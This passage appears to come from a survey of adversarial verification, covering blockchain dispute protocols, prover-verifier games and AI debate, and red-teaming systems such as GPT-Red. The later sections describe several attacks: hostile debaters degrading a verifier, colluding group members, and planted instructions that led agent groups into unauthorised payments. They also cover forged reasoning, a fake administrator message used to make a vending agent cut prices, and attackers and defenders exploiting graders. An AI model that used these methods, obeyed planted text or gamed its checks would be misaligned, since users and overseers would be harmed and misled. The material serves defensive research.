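BoLD runs all the disputes at once. As in the tournament, parties commit to whole histories, so the correct claim needs only one deposit and any honest party can continue its defence. Each claim has a timer that runs only while nobody has posted a competing claim. Honest parties can stop a false claim's timer by answering promptly, and if the attacker stops answering, the honest claim's timer runs instead. The dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims there are. Against 1,000 false claims, that means at most two weeks, compared with 11 weeks for a single-stage tournament by Alvarez and colleagues' formula. Arbitrum switched its main chain to BoLD on 12 February 2025.

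In exchange for this speed, the honest side has to answer every false claim itself. Hashing the state after every step would take too much computing, so BoLD first compares histories at widely spaced points and then examines smaller stretches at two finer levels. An attacker can force the honest side to match each of the attacker's deposits with one at the next level down, so the designers made the lower deposits smaller. In its documentation, Arbitrum recommends deposits of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether (Ethereum's currency) for the three levels, and calculates that the honest side then needs $1 for every $6.46 an attacker spends. Raising that ratio to 1,000 to 1 would require an opening deposit of a million ether, worth $2.56 billion at the time.

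An attacker with more than about 6.5 times the honest side's money could therefore exhaust it and win, as Nehab and colleagues point out. Their own protocol, Dave, instead limits how many matches the honest party fights at once and lets the dispute run longer. They compared the protocols under an attack costing three million ether, with no messages blocked.

| Protocol | Honest side's deposit (ether) | Its other expenses (ether) | Delay |
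|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage tournament | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

The honest side gets these sums back if it wins, but it has to raise the money first. Nehab worked on both the tournament and Dave, and BoLD's designers are more critical of the tournament. They consider the single-stage version impractical because of the hashing it requires, and calculate that an attacker could prolong the three-stage version for 27 weeks with fewer than 80 deposits. Dave avoids the extra stages by having the honest party supply a cryptographic proof for the one disputed stretch of computation.

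BoLD's deposits also account for the cost of delay. Arbitrum's documentation estimates that holding up $3.4 billion for a week would cost the money's owners about $3.27 million in lost returns, and recommends an opening deposit worth more than that. Small investors can pool their money to post it. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) instead lets an honest party with little money use its winnings from each round of disputes to pay for about twice as many in the next. Starting with one dispute, the party could deal with 1,000 challengers in ten rounds without raising a larger deposit.

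### How long a deadline should be

A deadline stops a dishonest party from stalling forever, but it also gives the attacker a target. Berger and colleagues analyse an attacker that bribes the operators who choose which messages go onto the chain. The chain has T slots before the deadline, and the honest party must get N messages through, one per slot. It has a budget of D and can offer D/N for each message. To stop it, the attacker has to win all but N − 1 of the slots, at D/N or more each, so it needs a budget of at least

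(T − N + 1) × D / N.

With 1,000 slots and 20 messages, the attacker needs about 49 times the honest party's budget, and with 2,000 slots, about 99 times. A longer deadline helps the honest party because the attacker must pay for nearly every slot, while the honest party needs only 20. If several independent operators can each include a message, the attacker's budget must also grow almost in proportion to their number.

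The result depends on the attacker paying again for each slot. An AI model that shared a machine with its opponent might need to act only once to stall it, and the opponent might then stay stalled until someone restarted it. A longer deadline would help only if someone noticed the stall in time.

A simple forfeit rule would punish an honest party for not answering even when an attacker was blocking its messages. Dave instead counts the rounds each claim loses and eliminates a claim only after it has lost more rounds than blocking could explain. An attacker must block messages for at least eight hours to make the honest party lose one round by timeout. An attacker who can block for a week in total can do this at most 21 times, so a claim that times out more often must belong to someone who is stalling on purpose.

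### Parties that would rather not do the work

All these protocols assume that an honest party is present. Arbitrum's documentation acknowledges that checking results may be unprofitable. If false results are rare, a validator saves money by letting others check, but if every validator does this, false results become safe to post. *Looking for Attention* (2025) similarly notes that dispute protocols depend on at least one honest validator who is watching, motivated and ready to act.

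*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption of honesty. Its Minimal Refereed Mechanism gives the same program to two parties that care only about their pay after computing costs. Each privately commits to an answer and a hash of its whole run. If the two reports match, both receive a modest fee. If they differ, the referee questions both parties and pays any winner a much larger reward and a loser nothing.

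Suppose the fee is $10, computing costs $4 and the reward is $100. The two parties could agree to submit the same made-up answer and each keep the full $10. But either could then make $96 by secretly running the program and reporting the truth to collect the reward. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, honest computation is the only equilibrium. The referee then only has to check that the reports match. This works even if the parties can talk to each other, as long as they can't make binding promises, such as a promise to share the reward.

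But the large reward could encourage tampering. If the referee counted silence as a loss, a party able to stall its opponent could deliberately submit a different answer and earn $100 instead of $10. The proof doesn't cover this interference.

### Choosing between two learned models

A dispute about a neural network's accuracy is harder to settle than one about a program's output, because checking a single step can't resolve it. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the two-party method to deciding which of two models makes fewer errors. In its motivating example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

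In the simplest protocol, the learner picks a sample of proteins and asks both provers what each model predicts and what actually happens. If the provers disagree, the learner checks one of the disputed values itself and accepts all the values from the prover that was right. So the learner needs at most one experiment, although the provers may need many.

A more elaborate protocol handles two models that rarely differ, for which an ordinary sample might contain no inputs where they disagree. When models are simply right or wrong on each input, the protocol usually picks one whose error rate is at most, say, 1% higher in relative terms than the better model's. With a single prover, the learner would need to check the truth for almost every possible input to do as well. However, the honest prover may need computing power that grows exponentially with the size of the inputs, and the paper shows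 that no general method can avoid this. An opponent could therefore exhaust the honest prover just by insisting on a comparison this precise.

Because the learner relies on one check, the honest prover's messages are also a valuable target for tampering. If an opponent altered some of the values the honest prover reported and the learner happened to check one of them, the learner would discard the honest prover's entire report.

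### What AI debate can borrow

Time limits carry over most directly to AI debate. Blockchain protocols often give each side its own clock, as in chess, so that one side can't use up the other's time by stalling. They also allow enough time for the longest interruption an attacker could cause, on top of the time needed for the moves. A debate could do the same if its operators knew how long an interruption might last. Ethereum's figure of a week is based on the expectation that its community would step in against a longer attack. An AI developer would need its own way to notice a stalled critic and restart it.

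Designers could also measure how much computing a proposer can force on a critic for each unit it uses itself, as BoLD's designers did with money. The tournament's advantage would not carry over to a long argument, though. Competing claims about one computation can eliminate each other because they contradict each other, but a proposer's thousand supporting claims are all on the same side, so the critic has to search them alone. Limiting the number of claims per round would protect the critic better.

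Deposits are harder to copy, since a model has no money to lose. Training can subtract reward for a false claim or a failed objection, but that penalty can't change the model once training stops. Giving a model a fixed amount of computing power for all its claims would still limit flooding after deployment.

All of this helps only if the referee can settle the last step exactly. The referee can do that for the weather program because everyone can agree on the code, the records and the rules of the machine. But when the dispute is over whether an AI-written research paper supports its conclusion, there is no equivalent of a single machine instruction for the referee to rerun.

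Like the debate theorems, the proofs assume that the attacker can't tamper with the honest party's machine. If the proposer had replaced the critic's copy of the weather program, both sides could commit to the same hash, and the referee would see no dispute. A rollup can survive one compromised validator because anyone with an intact machine can still defend the correct claim. A debate usually has only one critic. Running several on separate machines would bring it closer to the conditions of these theorems, provided they did not all share the same tampered training.

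## Experiments on provers and debaters: influence through messages and training data

An attacker in a blockchain dispute may delay, flood or outspend the honest party. In experiments with language models, an adversary can usually only write messages, which the experimenters deliver unaltered. In several of these experiments, however, the messages become training data, so a deceptive participant can affect the judge model long after the exchange ends.

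### Training a verifier against a deceptive prover

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) designed their prover-verifier game to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and that the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind can write.

In the theoretical version, the verifier v gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. For a problem x, let h be the helpful prover's solution and s the sneaky prover's. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z has the right final answer and 0 if it does not. The verifier's loss is the average over all problems of

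½ ℓ(v(x, h), c(x, h)) + ½ ℓ(v(x, s), c(x, s))

where ℓ is a penalty that reaches zero only when the score matches the correctness. One common penalty, cross-entropy, is −log v for a correct solution and −log(1 − v) for an incorrect one. An incorrect solution that scores 0.9 then costs the verifier 2.3, while one that scores 0.1 costs it 0.11.

The prover's reward must meet two conditions. Any solution that fits the prover's role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) must receive a higher reward than any solution that does not. Among solutions that fit, those the verifier scores higher must receive a higher reward.

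For the actual training, Kirchner and colleagues changed both formulas. The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct (z₊) and one incorrect (z₋), with the loss

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λV²

V is an unbounded score, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the small λ term keeps scores near zero. Ignoring that term, the verifier's loss is 0.13 when the correct solution scores two points higher than the incorrect one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

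The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and its reward depended on how far each one scored above the batch's average. A sneaky prover earned 1.5 for an incorrect solution 1.5 points above average and lost 1.5 for a correct one with the same score. It lost 1 point for any solution at or below the average. This breaks the first theoretical condition, because a sneaky prover loses less for a correct solution barely above average than for an unconvincing incorrect one. A reward closer to the theory worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover came to write in a different style in each role, which let the verifier tell the roles apart without learning to find errors.

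The verifiers were tested against new provers trained only for the sneaky role. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained open to some of these attacks until the fourth round of training. After the initial round, no attack on a verifier ten times larger succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and a very small one made training unstable. The human checkers had 45 seconds per solution. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for them to spot comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

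Later verifiers train on sneaky solutions, but an automatic grader labels these by comparing the final answer with the known one, so the prover cannot choose the labels. The prover also cannot do lasting damage to the verifier's weights, because every round starts again from the original models and only the mixture of training data changes.

Provers can also influence each other through shared weights, without any messages. The helpful and sneaky provers are a single network with different prompts, so training one role also changes the other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues name the shared weights as a possible cause. Training the sneaky role may therefore have made the helpful prover less accurate, even though neither broke a rule.

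### Separating the answer from its explanation

Training the prover to write easily checked solutions also made it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. It solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and its weights are then fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it.

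The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, even if wrong. In the sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving it. The verifier still learns to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

In this game, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. Kim and Lee prove that the resulting strategies form an equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator never changes the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts that translator's correct translations, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that anyone could write.

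The proof that an equilibrium must have these properties is short. A verifier that classified every solution correctly would have zero loss, so the equilibrium verifier must have zero loss too. If it gave an incorrect solution a score above zero, the sneaky translator would gain by writing that solution, and the verifier's loss would then be above zero. The verifier must also give correct translations the maximum score, or its loss would again be above zero. A translator that changed the solver's answer would always gain by restoring it.

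The first step assumes that the verifier could be any function, including a perfect classifier. A small neural network can't represent every function, so the theorem describes the goal of training but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Like the debate theorems, it covers only influence through messages.

The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single prover trained with a method similar to the 2024 one scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

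The translator cannot alter the solver, the labels or the verifier's weights. However, the verifier trains on stored translations from every earlier round. If a translator could edit these translations, it could tamper with the training of every later verifier.

### Deciding who can send messages to whom

These games have one route from prover to verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives a general way to specify the routes when there are more participants. Its definition lists the agents and the channels, each of which is a group of agents. The rule μ(c, t) determines which agents may send a message in channel c at time t. Agents see only the messages in their own channels, and the verifier announces its decision in a channel of its own.

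Small changes to these lists produce different schemes. In the simplest, a prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In another, the verifier can question the prover over several turns. A third has two provers that may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during questioning. In theory, the third scheme lets the verifier settle a larger class of problems than debate or a single prover does.

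In the weather program example, the verifier could ask both provers what the program's memory held at step 500,000. To defend a false result, the provers would have to give matching answers to a question they might not have prepared for. A hidden channel would let them coordinate their answers, removing the verifier's advantage without either of them tampering with the verifier.

The definition also gives a precise test for some kinds of tampering, such as writing in someone else's channel or out of turn. Like the formal definition of debate, it does not cover attacks on code or compute.

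Hammond and Adam-Day compared the schemes on 4,877 programming questions, each with one correct solution and one containing a small bug. GPT-4o acted as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier, and both were trained for eight rounds. Every scheme improved on a verifier trained alone. The two best schemes, which raised accuracy by around 11%, had the verifier question either a single cooperating prover or a separated pair of them. The scheme with the separated pair also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged on all ten attempts.

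Debate did less well because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the debater arguing for rejection had the easier job because it only had to claim one bug, while its opponent had to defend every line. Training then made the verifier more prone to reject, because it kept only the attempts in which the verifier had guessed right. When they replaced some of the guesses with the true answers, debate's worst-case results improved greatly. Its poor results therefore came at least partly from the training method rather than from its channels.

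The channels themselves mattered more in a simpler task, deciding whether two networks of points had the same structure. The verifier could solve it by picking a point in one network and asking the prover for its match in the other, but it had no way to ask in the one-message scheme. No participant in any of these tests could send a message outside its assigned channels.

A protocol can also limit a message's influence. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the verifier ignores how persuasive an explanation sounds and counts only the checks that the claim passes. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets ten requirements, and a person repeatedly checks one at random. If at least one requirement fails, each check has at least a 10% chance of finding a failure, whatever the model writes. If the person made no mistakes, 29 checks would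 keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. But if the person wrongly failed 1% of checks, a true claim would pass all 29 only about 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of error bound holds against any prover that can only answer questions. The bound depends on the person comparing the schedule with fixed records, so a model that could edit those records could make a false claim pass every check. In two of their simulations, which had no human participants, a second language model played the verifier and rejected most of the wrong answers the prover was told to defend.

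### A debater that defends the right answer and misleads the verifier

Developers can train a verifier on debate transcripts to improve its later judgements, a method called debate distillation. They would normally measure success on the question under debate. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, ask whether a hostile debater could help the verifier with that question while making it worse at a related one. For example, a verifier might become better at judging whether code works but worse at judging whether it is secure.

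One of their examples uses a short story about a woman called Ann. The monitored question, which the developers test, asks what Ann did not receive from a mail-order company. The hidden question, which they leave out of training, asks which day a parcel arrived, and the correct answer is Tuesday. The hostile debater defends the right answer to the monitored question but also mentions that the mailman brought a letter on Wednesday. After training on the transcripts, the verifier answers that the parcel came on Wednesday.

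In the threat model, one debater is honest and the adversary controls the other. The adversary knows the questions and their answers. It can shape its own arguments but cannot change the labels, the training objective or the verifier's weights. A stronger adversary may also read those weights, and the experiments gave it this access by tuning the hostile transcripts against the original verifier. The rules let the debater write its side of the transcript, so this attack is not opponent tampering, but the damage to the verifier's learning may be just as hard to see.

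The audit compares the verifier before and after training. For each wording of the hidden question, it calculates

Δ = (fall in the probability of the right hidden answer) / (rise in the probability of the right monitored answer)

with a small minimum in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the first probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the second rises from 0.5 to 0.9, Δ is 0.5. A wording counts as a counterexample if Δ exceeds a chosen threshold.

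The audit has two stages.

1. A language model writes 100 paraphrases of the hidden question, and the auditor looks for a counterexample among them. Finding one ends the audit.
2. If there is none, two language models each write up to 100 fresh paraphrases, independently of one another. The auditor uses these to estimate how rare counterexamples must be.

In the second stage, if a share τ of all paraphrases is free of degradation, the chance of drawing t clean ones in a row is τᵗ. After t clean results, the auditor can state with confidence 1 − η that the clean share is at least η^(1/t). At 95% confidence, 100 clean paraphrases give a lower bound of about 97%. A single degraded paraphrase reduces the bound to zero. The guarantee remains valid if the auditor checks each result before deciding whether to continue. The lower of the two models' bounds applies to both.

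Wang and colleagues tested three verifiers, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, on 222 pairs of questions about stories and 101 pairs about science. They trained one copy of each verifier on honest transcripts and another on hostile ones, using the same objective. For the largest verifier, the audit found counterexamples on 103 of the 222 hidden story questions after hostile training and on 90 after honest training. On the science questions, the counts were 40 and 35 out of 101. All three verifiers had more counterexamples and lower average bounds after hostile training.

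An ordinary accuracy test would have missed much of this. On the story questions, all three verifiers were more accurate on hidden questions after hostile training than after honest training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against catastrophic forgetting, in which new training broadly erases old abilities, though they say more selective forgetting may contribute. An accuracy test would have revealed more on the science questions, where the largest verifier's accuracy on hidden questions fell from 62.4% before training to 49.5% after hostile training, and another verifier's also fell.

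The extra harm from the hostile debater looks modest. Honest training alone produced 90 counterexamples, and a difference of 13 in 222 could easily be chance in a single comparison. Chance is less likely given that the difference went in the same direction for all three verifiers. But the training sets also differed in size, with 222 honest story transcripts and 184 hostile ones, so hostile wording may not explain the whole difference.

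The audit's bound applies to the paraphrases that the two chosen models tend to write, and may be too optimistic for other wordings. A more serious limit is that the auditor must already know the hidden question and its correct answer. The audit can check a suspected weakness, but a developer who never thought to ask about parcel deliveries would not find the weakness there.

### How far one hostile member can mislead a group

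Much of the experimental work on hostile debaters uses a different kind of debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote or pass their answers to a coordinating model. The designers intend all the models to seek the right answer, so a hostile one is an intruder rather than an assigned opponent. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues in which one hostile model in a group of three lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

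In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack by placing one hostile model in a group with three honest ones for three rounds of debate on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The attack cut the group's accuracy from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier attack they tested cut it to 43%. A monitoring model flagged the new attack in 13% of debates and the earlier one in 59%.

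The intruder knew the honest models' instructions and had practised on a simulation of them built from old transcripts. During the debate, it could only send messages and declare an answer. Ju and colleagues counted only the honest models' votes, so the fall in accuracy came from honest models settling on wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark shows that a group can also fail with very little persuasion. Three of five members colluded to support the same wrong answer. On tasks that the group had answered correctly without an attack, the final answer was wrong 28.30% of the time under collusion, but only 3.26% of the honest members that began with the right answer abandoned it. Because the colluders were already a majority, the coordinating model could side with them even if no honest member changed its answer.

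Models can change their answers without being persuaded. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o reconsidered questions they had disagreed on and changed 37% of their answers without seeing each other's. Of the answers that stayed the same in that test, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer when the models saw what the others had chosen, and some of those switches were corrections.

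This instability affects the two attack results differently. Ju and colleagues compared overall accuracy with and without an intruder, so random changes could raise or lower accuracy in both conditions. The 28.30% figure counts only tasks the group initially got right, and the group might have failed some of those on a second attempt even without an attack.

### Arguments, instructions and wasted effort

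A false argument and a prompt injection can produce the same wrong verdict, so a test that records only the verdict cannot show which one caused it. In the weather dispute, "the program handles cold months because it starts from the first reading" is a false argument, while "reviewers must report no bugs" is an injected instruction.

Liu and colleagues tested planted text and hostile members separately, and recorded the models' actions as well as their answers. When they added misleading documents to the material a model could look up, debate reduced the attack success rate on factual questions to 74% of the rate for a single model.

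Discussion gave groups of models some protection against false information, but in office tasks with files and email it also spread planted instructions that a single model might have ignored. When the instruction called for reading a forbidden file, groups carried out unauthorised actions 1.93 times as often as single models did. In one case, the user had authorised only a change of address, but an instruction to read another file led the group to make a payment, which the same attack on a single model did not. If one model follows planted text, it can repeat the text's contents in its answer, and the others may then act on them.

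Messages can also use up the computing power of the model that reads them. In *MAD-Spear* (2025), an attack filled the discussion with misleading answers from fake members. Honest models repeatedly rechecked their conclusions and used far more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Models trained to reason at length relied more on their own first answers and resisted the attack better.

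Ju and colleagues reduced the harm from persuasion by training honest models on attacked debates to prefer the answers they had given without the intruder. The training largely removed the effect of both their own attack and the strongest earlier one. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested a cruder defence, which discouraged models from adopting other members' answers, whether right or wrong. It suppressed helpful changes of answer along with harmful ones and did not detectably improve accuracy.

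### Harm that isolation would not prevent

Most of these experiments already isolate the adversary, which cannot reach another model's files, programs or processor. Ju and colleagues' intruder still cut accuracy by 44 points. Stricter isolation would not have helped, because all the harm came through messages that the rules allowed.

For the same reason, the results provide little evidence about attacks on code or compute. Measuring their effects would require comparing a hostile debater that can only argue with the same debater given some way to stall or alter its opponent. None of these studies makes that comparison. MADBench comes closest, with tests that change the documents and tool descriptions a model reads, or the coordinating model's instructions. A debater that made such changes against the rules would be tampering. But the experimenters made these changes themselves, so the tests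 measure how altered inputs affect a group, not whether a debater could alter them or would try to.

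## Published red-teaming systems: rules on what the attacker may change

In the debate experiments, an adversary could mislead another model only by sending it messages. Red-teaming systems let an attacker model write inside the material a defender model is working with, such as a web page, email or file. Their designers therefore have to decide which parts the attacker may change and make sure it gains nothing by changing the rest.

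OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is the most fully documented public example of such training at scale. Wallace and colleagues built the attacker from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. They trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. They say in OpenAI's announcement that the company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders cannot use its skills.

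### One round of GPT-Red's training

Each round has seven steps.

1. The training program picks a task, a starting set of files and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. It also tells the attacker what a real adversary might know, such as the user's latest message.
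3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns zero reward.
5. The program inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender resumes its work from there.
6. The program scores the two sides separately. The attacker needs to achieve its goal, while the defender needs to resist the attack and finish the user's task.
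7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker and defender are scored separately, so both can lose a round. If the defender ignores the attack but does the user's task badly, the attacker has failed, but the defender has not done what its designers want.

The trial runs let the attacker look for each defender's particular weaknesses. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. After training against nine defenders, it found attacks that worked on one model but often failed on the others.

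In most tasks, the attacker submits a piece of text, and the program inserts it into the defender's run at a place chosen beforehand. Because the attacker never edits the run directly, it can't break the rule about location. Rules about what the text may contain are harder to enforce, so the program also needs a validity check.

### What the attacker may edit and see

In GPT-Red, the attacker may change only one tool response or some unprivileged files. It could replace one search result, for example, or alter a market report that the defender had downloaded to make slides. It may not change privileged material such as AGENTS.md, a file in which users give a coding agent standing instructions. In chat tasks, it writes one message of lower priority than the instructions it is trying to override. When it replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts the defender needs to complete the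 user's task.

Wallace and colleagues say these rules confine the attacker to untrusted third-party content. That category can be broad. In one of their examples, the attacker's text appears in the output of a command the defender ran to test a coding project.

The attacker can read more than it can edit. After a trial, it often sees the probability the defender gave each token, and it sometimes sees everything the defender did. Few outside attackers would know this much, so the training is more demanding for the defender.

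*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from feedback. The attacker plants text in tool results at several points in one task. It can see the defender's public actions but not the defender's private instructions or reasoning. Against an untrained defender, the attacker succeeded in 38.8% of cases when it could see those actions and its own earlier attempts, and in 29.6% when it could see neither.

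### Checks on invalid attacks

Wallace and colleagues warn that attackers can cheat by editing parts of the defender's run that no realistic adversary could control. For example, someone who controls a web page cannot change how the defender's search tool works or how it formats its results. An attacker that learned to win this way would be little use for finding real weaknesses, and the defender would train against attacks it will never meet.

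To prevent this, the training program uses ordinary code and language models to reject invalid attacks. It may require the text to match the tool's normal output format or stay within a length limit. Wallace and colleagues call these checks highly effective based on a qualitative assessment, but they don't report how often attacks were invalid or estimate how many invalid attacks got past the checks.

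Those figures would matter more as the defender improved, because valid attacks would succeed less often and even a small gap in the checks would be worth exploiting. Suppose that invalid attacks always succeed unless the checks catch them, and that caught attacks get zero reward, as do valid attacks that fail. If valid attacks succeed half the time, cheating is the better strategy only when the checks miss more than half of the invalid attacks, but if valid attacks succeed 4% of the time, the checks need to miss only slightly more than 4%.

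One remedy is to give the attacker a small reward for staying within the rules. In CoER, a successful attack earns 1, while a failed attack earns 0.05 if its format was valid and nothing otherwise. In the 4% example, a similar reward for valid attempts would raise their average reward from 0.04 to 0.088. The checks could then miss almost 9% of invalid attacks before cheating earned more than following the rules.

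### Attacks that exploit the grader

An attacker can also obey the editing rules and still win unfairly by exploiting how the program scores answers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *IH-Challenge*, an earlier OpenAI project whose tasks GPT-Red's designers later expanded. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and an empty slot that the attacker fills with a lower-priority message. A short Python program grades the answer. The designers can write this program before they know what the attack will be because the attacker cannot change the high-priority instruction.

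They also kept the tasks easy. Otherwise, an attacker could win by making the work itself too hard, for example by turning a simple counting task into one with thousands of words to count.

Attackers in OpenAI's experiments still found gaps. One asked for a data structure at least 50 levels deep, which made the defender likely to misplace a bracket and break a formatting rule. In another case, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese and the grader counted the characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks. These tricks could also distort training, since a defender penalised for a reasonable reply in Chinese may learn to avoid the language.

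A fixed program cannot easily grade jailbreaks, in which the attacker tries to get the defender to produce content it should refuse. GPT-Red's designers use a rubric that measures how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and two filters. The first rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The second rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

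Guo and colleagues had warned that when both models train at once without rewards that a program can calculate, their goals may drift away from real robustness. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of this in AdvGame, a system developed at Meta. Its judge, a language model, normally picks the better of two responses. In one experiment, the judge instead scored each response separately. Both models' rewards then looked better, but the defender gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 8.5% under the usual judge.

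Defenders can exploit graders too. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that gives a defender zero reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, since this could be an easy way to evade the scorer. AdvGRPO also scores the attacker's prompt zero if the attacker starts answering the harmful request itself, which often happened in longer conversations.

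### Prompt injection as a learned attack

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote simple orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that looked like the defender's private reasoning, and the defender would treat the forged text as its own reasoning and act on it. GPT-Red put this text in a field it was allowed to edit, so it broke no rule. But the effect was much like writing directly into the defender's reasoning, which would be tampering.

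On a benchmark of these forgeries, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had learned to put higher-priority instructions first, but it had not trained against GPT-Red or its predecessors. The two models also differ in other ways, so red-teaming may not explain the whole improvement. A controlled experiment with a smaller model provides better evidence of its effect. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders that faced fixed attackers.

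To test attacks hidden in tool results, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public competition from late 2025 and excluded them from GPT-Red's training. According to the announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human competitors. Against GPT-5.6, its success rate was below 4%.

The 4% figure is too pessimistic in one way, because the test left out the other safeguards that surround the model in a real product. It may be too optimistic in others. GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, although in different scenarios. The figure is also an average over attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. GPT-5.6's robustness was lower, from just over 50% to 89%, on other test sets, which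 included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and types of task left out of training.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In CoER, the trained defender failed in 0.25% of cases when the attackers had one attempt in total, and in 4.97% when they had eight (two for each of four attackers).

A stricter test is to freeze the finished defender and keep training the attacker against it. When Guo and colleagues did this with a model trained on their tasks, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. In the CoER version of the test, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. But that attacker started from the same small model as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

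Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by sending the agent messages, including one with forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

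### Self-RedTeam and its safety theorem

In the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, called Self-RedTeam, the attacker disguises harmful and harmless requests and writes the defender's whole prompt. Unlike GPT-Red, the system comes with a theorem about the defender's safety. The theorem concerns a zero-sum game with the objective

min_A max_D E[r(a, D(a))]

Here A is the attacker's strategy, a is a prompt it writes, D(a) is the defender's response and E is the average over prompts. The reward model r scores an unsafe response −1 and a safe one between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to minimize the average score, and the defender tries to maximize it.

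At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Under the theorem, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and bring the average down to −1. An equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium is −1.
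3. A defender that refused every request would score at least 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore improve by switching to constant refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The last step depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a plain refusal scores zero because it is safe but unhelpful. If the reward model scored some refusals as −1, the defender would have no guaranteed way to avoid the worst score.

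The theorem does not prove that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the reward model gives a score of at least zero. The actual training also uses rewards that are not zero-sum. Both models earn a reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public answer, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the original request, so that a harmless request stays harmless when the attacker rewrites it.

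Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as limits on each side's strategies and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of the limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the constant refusal used in the proof. Repairing the argument would require a permitted defender that responds safely to every prompt and an attacker that is free to send the same dangerous prompt every time.

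The reward for preserving intent stops the attacker from changing the question to its advantage. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, it kept the original intent only about 60% of the time by the end of training. It also came to use a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

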